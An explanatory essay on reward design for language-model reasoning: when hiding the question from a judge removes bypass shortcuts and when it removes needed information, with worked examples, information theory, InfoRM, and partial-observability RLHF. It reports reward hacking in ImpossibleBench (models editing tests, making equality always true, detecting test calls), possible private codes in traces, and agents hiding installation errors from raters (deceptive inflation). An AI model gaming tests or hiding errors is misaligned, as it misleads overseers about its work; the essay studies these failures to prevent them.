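# Hiding inputs from a judge: when it removes shortcuts from a training signal and when it removes needed information

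## What it means to hide an input from a judge

Much of the training that makes a language model useful relies on ratings. The model writes something, a judge rates it, and an update makes highly rated writing more likely. People can be the judge, but they are slow and expensive, so developers often use another model. They then have to decide whether the judge may read everything the first model read or only what the first model wrote. Hiding an input from the judge means withholding some of what the first model read, so that the judge has to base its rating on the writing.

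A baker makes 36 muffins in the morning and half as many in the afternoon. How many is that in total? One model reads this word problem and writes out some reasoning. A second model reads the reasoning and assigns a probability to each possible answer. The first model's reward is the probability assigned to the correct answer, 54. The first model might calculate that the afternoon batch is 36 / 2 = 18 muffins and write that these are added to the morning's 36. Or it might only write a plan to find the number for each part of the day and then combine them.

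If the second model can read the problem too, it can do the arithmetic unaided. It might put 0.97 on 54 after the worked reasoning and 0.96 after the plan. If it can read only the reasoning, the plan gives it nothing to calculate with, and the two probabilities might be 0.90 and 0.02. These figures are invented, but researchers do run this kind of test. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) measures how legible a model's reasoning is by giving a reader model an unfinished piece of it, without the problem, and asking for the answer. (RLVR is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check of the final answer supplies the score.)

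### Terms

The policy is the model being trained. The trace is the reasoning it writes before its answer; most of the literature calls this chain of thought. The judge scores the policy's output, and can be a language model, a reward model trained to imitate human ratings, or a person. The policy and the judge can also be the same model. *BOW* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate off-the-shelf model as the judge, and its weights never change. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) uses one network to write the trace and then predict the answer from it, and training changes both abilities together.

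A shortcut is a way to get a high score without doing what the developer wanted. The clearest examples come from coding. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in programming benchmarks to contradict the written specification, so a model could pass only by cheating. Some models edited the tests. Others redefined the equality operator so that every comparison returned true, or wrote code that counted how many times a test had called it and changed its output accordingly.

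The muffin example shows a different kind of shortcut, a bypass, which is the main concern here. In a bypass, the judge reaches the right prediction from some other input and ignores the text it is supposed to score. The policy in the example writes a useless plan and still scores 0.96 because the judge solved the problem without using the plan.

Even when the problem is withheld, the trace can give the judge the answer. A trace that ends with "so the answer is 54" will score well whatever reasoning precedes it. This is leakage, where the target reaches the judge directly. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, guard against it by deleting exact matches of the answer from the trace before the judge reads it. They also worried that a policy might copy the withheld question into its trace, so they built a stricter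 measure that removes paraphrases of the question as well. Shen and colleagues instead instruct their policy to restate whatever the prediction depends on, and object only to information that reaches the judge by a separate path. Both positions are reasonable, because restating a couple of relevant facts helps a trace stand on its own, while copying in the whole question lets the judge bypass the reasoning again.

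Whether the policy can paste text into its trace for the judge depends on how long the trace can be. An information bottleneck limits what can pass from the input to the judge. Removing an input is one way to create a bottleneck, and capping the trace's length is another. In one experiment, Viteri and colleagues give the policy 200 tokens (word fragments) of a Wikipedia article and allow it a 50-token trace, from which the judge must predict the next 100 tokens. Neither the passage nor its continuation fits in the trace word for word. The cap is weaker protection on question-answering tasks, because the answer is shorter than the trace. The argument for those tasks is that a hard problem takes more steps than the network can perform while it reads the question, so the policy has no finished answer to put in the trace until it has written some reasoning. Viteri and colleagues also acknowledge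 that a jointly trained writer and reader could use a private code, which is wording that passes information its plain meaning does not convey. A penalty for drifting away from the original model's writing style discourages such codes but does not rule them out.

A reconstructor is a judge that scores a text by how well it can rebuild a hidden input from it, as when a model tries to recover a picture from a written description. It needs more information than the judge in the muffin example, which can predict 54 without knowing that the baker made muffins and not rolls. A good trace for that judge can omit this fact, but a reconstructor would penalise the omission. There is also less choice about hiding the input from a reconstructor, since one with access to it could simply copy it.

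### How a score changes the policy

Reinforcement learning is the procedure that turns these scores into a different model. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, use a common version. For each question the policy writes several traces, say G of them, and each trace i gets a reward r_i. The algorithm compares each reward with the average of the others:

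A_i = r_i − (1 / (G − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} r_j

The result, A_i, is the trace's advantage. The update then slightly adjusts the model's weights to make traces with a positive advantage more probable and traces with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The policy learns only from differences between its own attempts, without being told what a good trace looks like.

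Suppose that in the muffin example the policy writes one worked trace and three plans. When the judge cannot see the problem, the rewards are 0.90, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02, and the worked trace has an advantage of 0.88. When the judge can see it, the rewards are 0.97, 0.96, 0.96 and 0.96, and the advantage is only 0.01. The policy scores better in the second case but learns far less about writing traces. Shen and colleagues prove that, in the limiting case, an ideal judge with the full context gives every trace the same reward, so the expected update to the trace-writing is zero.

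Real training is less clear-cut than the limiting case. Both Shen's and Viteri's groups rescale rewards within each batch of attempts. Viteri and colleagues state the rule, which is to subtract the batch average and then divide by the standard deviation. Under that rule, the worked trace gets a reward of about 1.73 in both sets of muffin rewards, so a gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 0.88. It then matters whether so small a gap still tracks the quality of the trace or is mostly noise in the judge's probabilities.

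A judge that can see the question can bypass the trace, but how far a policy comes to depend on this varies with the task. The muffin problem is easy, but Viteri and colleagues also trained on sums of fifteen numbers, which a model cannot reliably do at a glance, so a running total in the trace can help the judge. In the experiments of Kwiatkowski and colleagues, the judge always sees the question. Under a reward based on the log-probability of the reference answer, one model's traces shrank from about 474 tokens to 9 on long mathematical proofs but stayed near 300 on problems with short answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues offer several hypotheses but no complete explanation.

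For the hidden version, Viteri and colleagues reward the policy with

R = ln π(answer | trace) − ln π′(answer | trace′)

where π is the model in training, π′ is a frozen copy from before training, and trace′ is a trace written by that frozen copy. The reward therefore measures improvement over the starting point. Their comparison model differs in one respect: it also conditions on the question when it scores the answer. Before training, the model's trace for a long sum listed the numbers and gave a wrong total. After training with the question withheld, it added them one at a time (6 + 89 = 95, then 95 + 38 = 133), so a reader could follow the calculation without the original list. Viteri and colleagues are careful about what such a trace establishes. It is sufficient for reaching the answer, but the network could still have found the answer some other way and written the steps afterwards.

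### Where the correct answer comes from

The judge needs a target to predict. This approach is appealing because the target can come from the data itself, so nobody has to rate the policy's output. "Self-supervised" here means that one part of the data serves as the answer key for another. Ordinary language-model pretraining works this way, with the next word of a text as the target.

Shen and colleagues base their reward on the same idea. One of their contexts describes a marathon runner, dizzy from dehydration, who reaches an aid station and grabs a bottle of something. The policy reads this context and writes a trace about what the next word could be, without seeing the actual word. Here it reasoned that the runner needed to rehydrate and listed water, sports drinks, juice and electrolyte solution. The frozen judge read only that trace and assigned a probability of 0.76 to "water". The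 basic reward is the probability the judge assigns to the actual next word, so a trace that narrows the possibilities without naming the right word can still receive partial credit.

Other methods also take their targets from data. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the policy predict a whole segment of a document, from either the preceding text or the text on both sides, and bases the reward on a comparison with the real segment. *RLP* (2025) rewards reasoning that improves the prediction of ordinary text, including pages from the open web. *SSL4RL* (2025) extends the idea to models that handle both images and language, turning self-supervised tasks into rewards that need neither human annotation nor a model's judgment. The muffin problem is a borderline case because a person may well have written down the 54, but nobody had to rate the trace, which is the labour these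 methods save.

### Three different restrictions

Hiding an input from the judge is easy to confuse with two other interventions that also keep information or ability away from somebody.

Developers can hide an input from the policy. In *ImpossibleBench* the judge is a test suite, which the coding agent can normally read and edit. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agent, cheating fell to near zero, but the agent also did worse on the original, honest version of the benchmark, because tests contain a lot of information about what the code should do. Giving the agent read-only access restored its honest performance and stopped it from editing the tests, though an agent that can read a test can still write code that detects it. The trade-off resembles the one in hiding inputs from a judge, but this method limits what the policy can exploit and leaves the judge's inputs unchanged.

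Developers can also choose a judge that is less capable than the policy and show it everything. Research on debate, a method in which two models argue opposite answers before a judge, has used both arrangements. In some tasks of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), the debaters quote passages from an article that the judge cannot read. In an image task, the judge sees the same image and question as the debaters. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, hide no source text and rely on the gap between a strong debater and judges who are non-experts or, mostly, weaker models. Their survey of earlier work found that debate tends to help the judge when the debaters have a text that the judge lacks, but does not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when no text is hidden.

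Hiding questions from a judge differs in practice from using a weaker judge. A weak judge that can read the questions will still solve the easy ones alone, so the shortcut remains for part of the data, and for more of it whenever someone swaps in a better model. Withholding the questions removes this direct shortcut however capable the judge is. The information lost by hiding an input is also unavailable to judges at every level of ability. A stronger judge may notice an error that a weaker one missed, but it still can't check a quotation against an article it has never seen.

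### The question in two halves

Any input worth hiding contains more than a shortcut. The muffin problem contains the numbers that let a judge bypass the trace, but it also states which quantity to find. A trace that gives 36 for the morning and 18 for the afternoon is clear to someone who has the problem, but a judge without it cannot tell whether the target is the total, the difference or the afternoon's batch. If the judge also has no answer key and must decide for itself whether the trace is right, it cannot catch a policy that misread the problem and then reasoned correctly from that misreading.

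For each input a developer considers hiding, they need to find out which information in it serves only the shortcut and which the judge needs to score correctly.

When a judge that can't see the question gives a trace a low score, the policy may have skipped the reasoning or the judge may have lacked information it needed. A matrix task in Yu and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell which from the score alone. Their measure of sufficiency asks a judge to recover the policy's answer twice, once from the question and the trace and once from the trace alone, and counts the trace as sufficient if the two answers agree. On a task that calls for mirroring and cropping a grid of numbers, training on correct answers alone pushed traces towards high-level plans that name the operations without carrying them out, and these score badly. Yu and colleagues read a low score as a sign that the trace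 is vague, which is right if the trace is meant to show the work. But a list of operations can also be complete instructions for a reader who has the grid, and the judge that saw only the trace didn't have it.

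## What information theory says about hiding inputs

Information theory measures how much a text reduces a reader's uncertainty about a target, and how that amount changes when the reader has other information. For example, a list of operations on a grid is all a reader needs if they have the grid, but is useless without it.

### Information in bits

Suppose the target Y is a whole number from 1 to 8, with all eight equally likely. The uncertainty about it is its entropy:

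H(Y) = −Σ p(y) · log₂ p(y)

For eight equally likely values this comes to 3 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find the number. A context C then gives two clues: whether the number is even, and whether it is above 4. Two candidates remain, so the entropy that is left, H(Y | C), is 1 bit. The mutual information between context and target is the reduction:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C) = 3 − 1 = 2 bits

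A model that reads this context might write a trace T that mentions only whether the number is even. That leaves four candidates, so I(T; Y) is 1 bit. A better trace would include both clues and carry 2 bits. No trace written from the context alone can carry more, because the data-processing inequality says that I(T; Y) ≤ I(C; Y). If the clues leave 6 and 8, the model can name 6 in the trace, but that is a guess and adds no information.

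In 2000 Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed the information bottleneck, a rule for deciding what a summary should keep. In the form that Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, give, the best summary Z of an input X minimises

I(X; Z) − λ · I(Z; Y)

The first term measures how much information the summary stores about the input. The second subtracts the information that helps predict the target, weighted by λ. Lower scores are better. Suppose the two clues are printed in one of eight colours, which adds 3 irrelevant bits to the context. With λ = 2, copying everything scores 5 − 4 = 1, keeping only the clues scores 2 − 4 = −2, and keeping nothing scores 0, so the best summary keeps the clues and drops the colour. With λ = 0.5, the three scores are 4, 1 and 0, so the best summary drops the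 clues as well.

### Three ways to reward a trace

Shen and colleagues use these quantities in an appendix to *BOW* to compare three kinds of reward. They assume that the policy writes the trace from the context and that the trace does not affect the target. The next word of a novel, for example, stays the same whatever a model writes about it. So I(Y; T | C) = 0, which means that a reader who already has the context learns nothing more about the target from the trace.

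Their first theorem concerns a calibrated judge that reads only the trace. When a calibrated judge gives a number a probability of 0.25, that number is right a quarter of the time. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability the judge gives the correct answer, the average reward is −H(Y | T). The trace that mentions only evenness leaves four candidates at 0.25 each, so its reward is log₂ 0.25 = −2. The reward for a trace with both clues is −1. Because H(Y) is fixed, a policy that raises this average reward also raises I(T; Y).

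How far does a trace fall short of the context? The information that the context would still add for someone who has read the trace is

I(Y; C | T) = H(Y | T) − H(Y | C, T)

By assumption the trace adds nothing once the context is known, so H(Y | C, T) equals H(Y | C), and

I(Y; C | T) = H(Y | T) − H(Y | C)

For the evenness trace, the gap H(Y | T) − H(Y | C) is 2 − 1 = 1 bit, which is the information in the missing clue. The gap is zero exactly when the trace is sufficient, meaning it supports the same predictions as the context. H(Y | C) depends on the data and not on the policy, so training can close the gap only by lowering H(Y | T).

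The gap can be described as the information that the policy left out of the trace or as the information that the judge lost when the developer hid the context. A low score from a trace-only judge therefore can't distinguish between these two explanations.

This reward does not favour brevity. A trace that includes an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the ink, scores as well as one that leaves it out, and Shen and colleagues say they aim for sufficient traces, not minimal ones. Hiding the context therefore supplies only the prediction half of the bottleneck objective. A cap on the trace's length is a rough substitute for the compression half.

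The second theorem gives the judge the context as well. An ideal judge then assigns P(Y | C, T) = P(Y | C), so every trace for a given context and target earns the same reward r. Suppose the policy writes the two-clue trace with probability q and the evenness trace otherwise. Both now earn −1, so the expected reward is −1 for every value of q, and no change in q improves it. The general version is one line:

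E[ r · ∇ log π(T | C) ] = r · E[ ∇ log π(T | C) ] = 0

Here π(T | C) is the probability that the policy writes trace T, and ∇ is the direction in which changing the weights would raise that probability. The average on the right is zero because the probabilities of all possible traces add up to 1, so the policy can make some traces more likely only by making others less likely.

In the third case, no judge reads the trace. The policy writes a trace and then its own answer, and earns a reward if the answer matches the target. Shen and colleagues split the expected update into two parts. One adjusts the answer, given the context and the trace. The other adjusts the trace, weighting each trace by the average reward the policy earns after writing it. If the policy already answers from the context and ignores its trace, that average is the same for every trace, so the second part is zero, though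 the first can still improve accuracy. A policy can therefore reach the maximum reward with a trace unrelated to its answer. The theorem shows only that this is possible. When the policy needs the written steps to get the answer right, better traces lead to more correct answers, so training still reinforces those traces.

### Where the assumptions fail

The first theorem covers a logarithmic reward, but *BOW* trains on the probability itself, and the two rewards can rank traces differently. For example, one trace might lead a calibrated judge to give two candidates a probability of 0.5 each, while another leads it to give one candidate 0.75 and spread the rest evenly over 25 others. The second trace earns a higher average probability (0.565 against 0.5), even though it leaves about 2 bits of uncertainty and the first leaves 1.

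The judge's calibration is also doubtful. When Shen and colleagues showed two judges the same trace about the dehydrated marathon runner, one gave "water" a probability of about 0.76 and the other gave it 0.9995. At most one of these can be the right probability given that trace. If a judge is miscalibrated, the average logarithmic reward is −H(Y | T) minus a penalty for the mismatch between the judge's probabilities and the true ones. A policy can then raise its score by putting more information about Y into the trace, or by finding phrasings that bring this particular judge's probabilities closer to the true ones.

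The assumption that the trace doesn't affect the target holds when the target is the next word of an existing text. It fails when the target is the policy's own answer, as in the sufficiency measure of Yu and colleagues. Suppose a model is asked for any prime number below 10. There are four possible answers, which is 2 bits of uncertainty if they are equally likely. A trace that ends with the answer 7 removes that uncertainty, so even an ideal judge that has read the question gains 2 bits from the trace, and the second theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also doesn't apply if the policy looks something up while it reasons, because the trace can then contain facts that were never in the context.

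The assumption that matters most in practice is unlimited computation. An ideal judge extracts everything the context implies, however long the calculation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace this ideal reader with a limited one. They fix a set V of prediction rules that the reader is able to use, and define the remaining uncertainty as the smallest average loss that any rule in the set achieves:

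H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[ −log f(Y | X) ]

The usable information in X about Y is the drop from the uncertainty without X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible rule, these reduce to ordinary entropy and mutual information. Their example of the difference is an encrypted message. A reader with the public key and unlimited computation can recover the plain text, so both versions have the same mutual information with any target. A reader that can only process ordinary language gets almost nothing from the encrypted version and a good deal from the plain one. Decryption therefore increases usable information, although by the data-processing inequality no processing of a message can increase its mutual information with a target.

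Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the same measure to test datasets, says more carefully that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

A trace can do for a judge what decryption does for that reader. For a judge that sees the question, the trace is worth

H_V(Y | C) − H_V(Y | C, T)

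If the judge can see the question, a trace adds no information for an ideal judge and almost none on the muffin problem. On Viteri and colleagues' sums of fifteen numbers, however, a running total can add several bits, so training with a visible question can still improve traces on hard problems. As the judge becomes able to use more prediction rules, H_V(Y | C), its uncertainty about the answer given the question, falls or stays the same. The trace adds nothing for a judge that can solve the problem alone.

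A frozen language model used as a judge is a single fixed rule, so an irrelevant or confusing input can make its predictions worse. Under the definition, extra input never hurts, because the definition takes the best rule in the set and requires the set to include rules that ignore the input.

### The lamp and the switch

Suppose a question lists the many times someone presses a lamp's switch and asks whether the lamp is on at the end. The lamp is equally likely to start on or off, and the number of presses is equally likely to be odd or even. One bit, A, is true if the lamp starts on, and another, B, is true if the number of presses is odd. The final state is A xor B, which is true when exactly one of the two is true. For example, a lamp that starts on ends up off after an odd number of presses.

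A policy that counts the presses and writes "the number of presses is odd" has done the hard part of the task. A judge that sees only this trace still can't determine whether the lamp is on or off, because an odd number of presses reverses the starting state, and the trace doesn't include that state. The parity of the presses (B) gives 0 bits about the final state by itself and 1 bit when combined with the starting state (A).

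The table shows how many bits of information each judge has about the final state after reading each of four traces. All the judges can combine a starting state with an odd or even count, but the judge in the fourth column can't count a long list of presses.

| Trace | Judge sees only the trace | Judge also sees the starting state | Judge sees the whole question but can't count the presses | Judge sees the whole question and has unlimited computation |
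|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Count the presses, then work out the state." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "The number of presses is odd." | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "The lamp starts on. The number of presses is odd." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "The lamp ends up off." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the whole question is hidden, the judge gives the correct count the same score as the empty plan. If the judge sees the whole question and can count, it gives every trace full marks. Showing only the starting state separates the count from the plan, however capable the judge is. Showing the whole question to a judge that can't count works equally well until a better judge replaces it.

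A policy whose judge sees only the trace can also solve the problem by restating the starting state in the trace. Training would encourage this, since the restatement adds a full bit of information. But the last trace adds the same bit by just stating the result. None of the four judges can distinguish it from the reasoned version, because mutual information measures what a reader can predict from a text, not how the writer reached the result.

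*REV* (2022), a method for scoring written explanations, tries to discount such announcements. It compares an explanation R with a "vacuous rationale", a sentence that merely joins the question to its answer. Calling that sentence W, the score is the extra information in the explanation:

I(Y; R | W) = I(Y; R, W) − I(Y; W)

This would always be zero for an ideal reader, since W already contains the answer, so *REV* works with usable information instead. *RORA* (2024), a rival method, reports that restating the question gets a very high *REV* score of 0.436. *RORA* instead measures what an explanation adds for a reader who already has the question, arguing that human evaluators always have it. This makes sense for grading explanations meant for people, but in training, giving the judge the question brings back the risk that it solves the problem on its own.

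### A bottleneck inside the reward model

In all these arrangements a developer decides what the judge may read. A reward model can also learn what to ignore. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built one called InfoRM. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses.) InfoRM reads the whole prompt and response, compresses them into a vector Z of 128 or 256 numbers with some random noise added, and calculates the score from that vector. Its objective is to maximise

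I(Z; Y) − β · I(X; Z | Y)

where X is the pair of responses and Y is the person's choice. The second term counts what the vector stores about the responses beyond what bears on the choice, such as their length when length makes no difference to quality.

Nobody can calculate these terms exactly for a large model, so Miao and colleagues train on approximations. For the first, they use the ordinary loss for predicting which response the person preferred. For the second, they substitute I(X; Z), which is never smaller than the original term, and limit it with a penalty on how far the vector departs from pure noise. I(X; Z) includes everything the vector stores, even what the judge needs, so a large enough β will remove useful clues along with the colour of the ink. This is the same trade-off that Tishby, Pereira and Bialek described, with β in place of 1/λ.

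The InfoRM experiments used four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the trained policies' responses, seeing each pair in both orders. With Llama2-7B, the InfoRM policy beat one trained on a standard reward model in 58.5% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts and lost 13.9%. On harmlessness prompts, it won 63.6% and lost 7.6%. With all four language models, InfoRM's advantage on harmlessness shrank or disappeared when the opposing policy was trained with a standard reward model and a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. With Qwen2.5-7B, InfoRM won 29.7% of these harmlessness comparisons and lost 37.8%. InfoRM policies wrote substantially shorter responses, which fits the idea that the bottleneck removes a preference for length, but the quality of their responses to harmlessness prompts still declined late in training.

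With compression, InfoRM was about as accurate as the standard model on new comparisons of the kind it had trained on, though up to 0.4 points less accurate for two of the four language models. On four benchmarks from other sources, it was more accurate for every model, by 0.4 to 6.2 points. When β was below 0.1, Miao and colleagues saw signs late in training that policies were exploiting the reward model. Those signs disappeared at 0.1 and above, and the researchers chose 0.1 rather than a higher value to avoid compressing away useful information about preferences.

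Average accuracy is a poor guide to rare losses, though. A feature that settles one comparison in 1,000 and is irrelevant to the rest adds 0.001 bits to the prediction on average. Recording when the feature is present and which response it favours takes about 0.012 bits. At β = 0.1, the penalty for those bits is 0.0012, which exceeds the gain, so an ideal bottleneck would drop the feature even if that one comparison was about a dangerous instruction.

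Li and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that general compression can't guarantee the removal of any particular bias, because the objective has no term for that bias. If annotators tended to choose longer answers, length helps predict their choices, so the objective favours keeping it. Their own method penalises the information that the reward model holds about a named attribute, such as which response is longer. In policies trained from two starting models, InfoRM lowered average accuracy over nine benchmarks by 0.03 and 0.34 points, while their method raised it by 3.37 and 3.57. These tests of InfoRM come from the developers of a competing method, but not all the results were unfavourable. When Li and colleagues planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in the training responses to encourage flattery, InfoRM was more accurate overall than a standard reward model in all nine settings.

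Penalising a named attribute and removing an input by hand both require the developer to know the shortcut in advance. The penalty is also only partly effective. Li and colleagues' method reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.533 to 0.468, although some of the remaining correlation may be legitimate, since fuller answers can be better. Removing an input stops the judge from using the shortcut directly, but it also removes everything else in that input. InfoRM needs no list of shortcuts and can keep part of an input, but it does not guarantee which part it keeps.

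### Shortcuts with no input to hide

Compression can favour a shortcut when the shortcut is simpler than the reasoning it replaces. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build a theory of reasoning failures on this idea in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*. They divide what a model can learn from a problem into its logical structure and shortcut features, such as variable names or sentence length, that correlate with the right answer only in the training data. They assume that, on the training data, the logical structure doesn't help predict the reward once the shortcut features are known, and that the shortcut features are much easier to learn.

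It follows that a model can earn close to the maximum reward from the shortcut alone. That training will prefer this solution rests on the second assumption, and Chen and colleagues use the bottleneck objective only as a "conceptual surrogate" for the preference. For a model that does rely on the shortcut, they derive a lower limit on the expected loss on new problems:

loss ≥ (1 − η) · δ

Here η is the share of problem types on which the shortcut agrees with correct reasoning, and δ is the minimum average loss on the others. If η is 0.8 and δ is 0.5, the overall loss is at least 0.1, and more training examples of the same kind won't lower that minimum because they don't change η. The bound follows almost directly from the assumption that the model uses only the shortcut. It gives the minimum loss when a model relies on a shortcut, but doesn't estimate how often models do.

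Their third theorem concerns process supervision, in which a reward model grades each step of the reasoning and not just the answer. If a shortcut predicts the answer but can't produce valid steps, the step grades make it a losing strategy. To test this, they changed the rules in the prompts for 472 mathematics problems, for instance by stating that addition comes before multiplication. With supervision on answers alone, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 79.2% on the ordinary problems to 43.6% on the altered ones. With process supervision, it fell from 81.1% to 73.4%, and two other models showed the same pattern. The comparison supports process supervision more than the theory, because step grades also give the model more feedback on each problem.

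The shortcut in this experiment is the model's own memory of ordinary arithmetic, so a developer could not remove it by hiding an input. Hiding the question might make things worse, because the question contains the altered rule. A judge with neither the question nor an answer key would find nothing wrong with a calculation in the usual order. It could catch the error only if the trace restated the rule. Chen and colleagues found that models trained on answers alone often restated the new rule but then calculated by the old one.

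## Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A judge without an answer key has to guess what it didn't see, and the policy may be able to influence that guess. People who rate AI agents are often in this position. An agent installing software might run dozens of commands while its user reads only a short log, and the agent may be able to keep errors out of the log.

### Rating the log instead of the installation

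Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model this situation mathematically. A policy produces a sequence of events s, which has a true value G(s) to the person rating it. The rater sees only an observation o, such as the log, and has a belief B(s | o) about how likely each sequence is given that observation. The apparent value of the observation is the average over those possibilities:

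V(o) = Σ_s B(s | o) · G(s)

When comparing two observations, the rater prefers the first with probability

σ(β · [V(o) − V(o′)])

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference into a probability, and a larger β means the rater picks the better-looking observation more reliably. Real people are less consistent than this, so Lang and colleagues consider the model optimistic.

Standard RLHF assumes the rater saw everything. With unlimited comparisons, it learns how good each sequence of events looks to the rater. Training then favours the policy that looks best on average, which may not have the highest average value.

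In one of their examples, an agent installs the drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, which lets programs run calculations on the card. The drivers alone are worth 1 to the user, and both are worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails, the total value is −4 when the log shows the error and −5 when the agent hides it. After a hidden failure, the log mentions only the drivers, exactly as it would if the agent had stopped there. The rater's suspicion is the probability they assign to a hidden failure when they read such a log.

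Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time and the rater's suspicion is 0.5. A log that mentions only the drivers then has an apparent value of 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2. An agent that hides errors gets 11 half the time and an apparent −2 the other half. Its apparent average is 4.5, but its true average is 3. The table compares this with a case where CUDA installs only one time in ten and suspicion is 0.9.

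| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True value, CUDA installs half the time | Apparent value, suspicion 0.5 | True value, CUDA installs one time in ten | Apparent value, suspicion 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

Suppose an attempt to install CUDA succeeds half the time. The agent should try the installation and show any errors, but it gets better ratings if it hides them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if raters overestimate its performance by more, on average, than they overestimate the reference policy's, and it also looks better to them.

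When CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, the agent should install the drivers and stop. But a suspicious rater mistakes stopping for a hidden failure, so the agent gets better ratings by openly trying to install CUDA, even though it usually fails. This is called overjustification. Raters underestimate the agent's policy by less than they would the reference policy, but the agent's policy has a lower true value. A student makes the same mistake by spending a whole weekly meeting proving to an adviser how much work they did, which leaves no time to plan the next steps. Lang and colleagues trained policies on a simulated rater with the numbers in the table, and the policies made both predicted mistakes.

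They also prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever ratings lead training away from the best policy, provided the same events always produce the same observation. If the policy that training favours looks better than the best policy but is worse, its apparent value must exceed its true value by a larger margin. That margin is the average overestimation minus the average underestimation, so the favoured policy must have higher overestimation, which is deceptive inflation, lower underestimation, which is overjustification, or both.

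With these values, suspicion above 5/6 stops the agent from hiding errors, but making raters more suspicious doesn't solve the problem in general. If CUDA's chance of installing is above zero but below one in three, stopping is the best choice, yet no level of suspicion makes it look best to the rater. A rater who knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly would get the average right, but Lang and colleagues consider that unrealistic.

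### When a developer can recover the true values

A developer who knows the rater's beliefs can try to work backwards from the ratings to the values behind them. Lang and colleagues prove that this recovers the true values, up to a constant that affects no decision, exactly when

ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

Here B converts the values of event sequences into apparent values, and Γ adds up the rewards for the states in a sequence to give its value. The set ker B contains every change to the values that leaves all the apparent values the same, so no rating would reveal it. The set im Γ contains every change that rewards for states could produce. The developer can recover the true values if zero is the only change in both sets.

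The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent told the computer to discard errors. Both versions are worth 11, but a rater who thinks them equally likely would give the same ratings if the error-hiding version were worth 21 and the other were worth 1, because the average would still be 11. If the developer's method happens to produce those values, the trained policy will hide errors.

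In another example, an agent installs the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a package for numerical work that logs only errors by default. If the log mentions only Python, either NumPy installed silently or the agent stopped. The rating of that log gives only a weighted average of the values of these two outcomes. However, the developer can work out the value of stopping by combining the ratings of other, unambiguous logs, and then solve for the value of a silent installation.

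Lang and colleagues tested four versions of these examples. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a method that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three, one of them by luck. They gave that method the simulated rater's exact beliefs. Small errors in those beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered values when the condition holds, but real people don't have beliefs about every detail of a complex system. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only the features that matter to the rater, or combining many cheap ratings of partial observations with a few expensive ratings of full ones.

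### People misled by models

Wen, Zhong and colleagues found a similar problem in experiments with human evaluators. They concluded in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that models had learned from an imperfect training reward to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. Lang and colleagues count this as evidence of deceptive inflation.

For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding only correct answers in question answering and only programs that passed every unit test in programming. Correctness increased, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. The question-answering reward did not depend on the models' explanations, which were generally unconvincing, so evaluators often marked themselves unsure. Rewarding correctness reduced the incentive to mislead evaluators but did not give them what they needed to recognise a correct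 answer.

### Why employers might want to see more, or less

Economists have studied a similar problem in employment. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considers an employer who can see a worker's results but not their effort. Results also depend on luck, so linking pay to results encourages effort but exposes the worker to risk. Holmstrom asks when also basing pay on another signal would help both the employer and the worker.

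Holmstrom's answer is that it helps whenever the signal says something about effort that the results do not, however noisy the signal is. A signal y is worthless only if the joint probability of the results x and the signal, given effort a, can be written as

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a)

Effort then appears only in h, which doesn't involve the signal. The results are therefore sufficient for judging effort, just as a trace can be sufficient for predicting an answer. A contract can give a noisy signal a small weight, so noise alone is not a reason to ignore it. For small changes in pay, the added risk matters much less than the improved incentive.

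Suppose a repairer's pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks, but some breakdowns come from a part the repairer can't control. If the employer finds out which part failed, they can pay the repairer more when it was that part. The repairer then loses less pay to bad luck and still has a reason to work carefully.

Economists call this the informativeness principle. According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, it is widely seen as the most robust result in its field. But Holmstrom notes that an informative signal may not help if the contract must take a simple form, such as a straight-line formula, and the result ignores the cost of collecting the signal. Dye and Sridharan (2005), in *Moral Hazard Severity and Contract Design*, find that whether a variable belongs in a contract also depends on how severe the incentive problem is.

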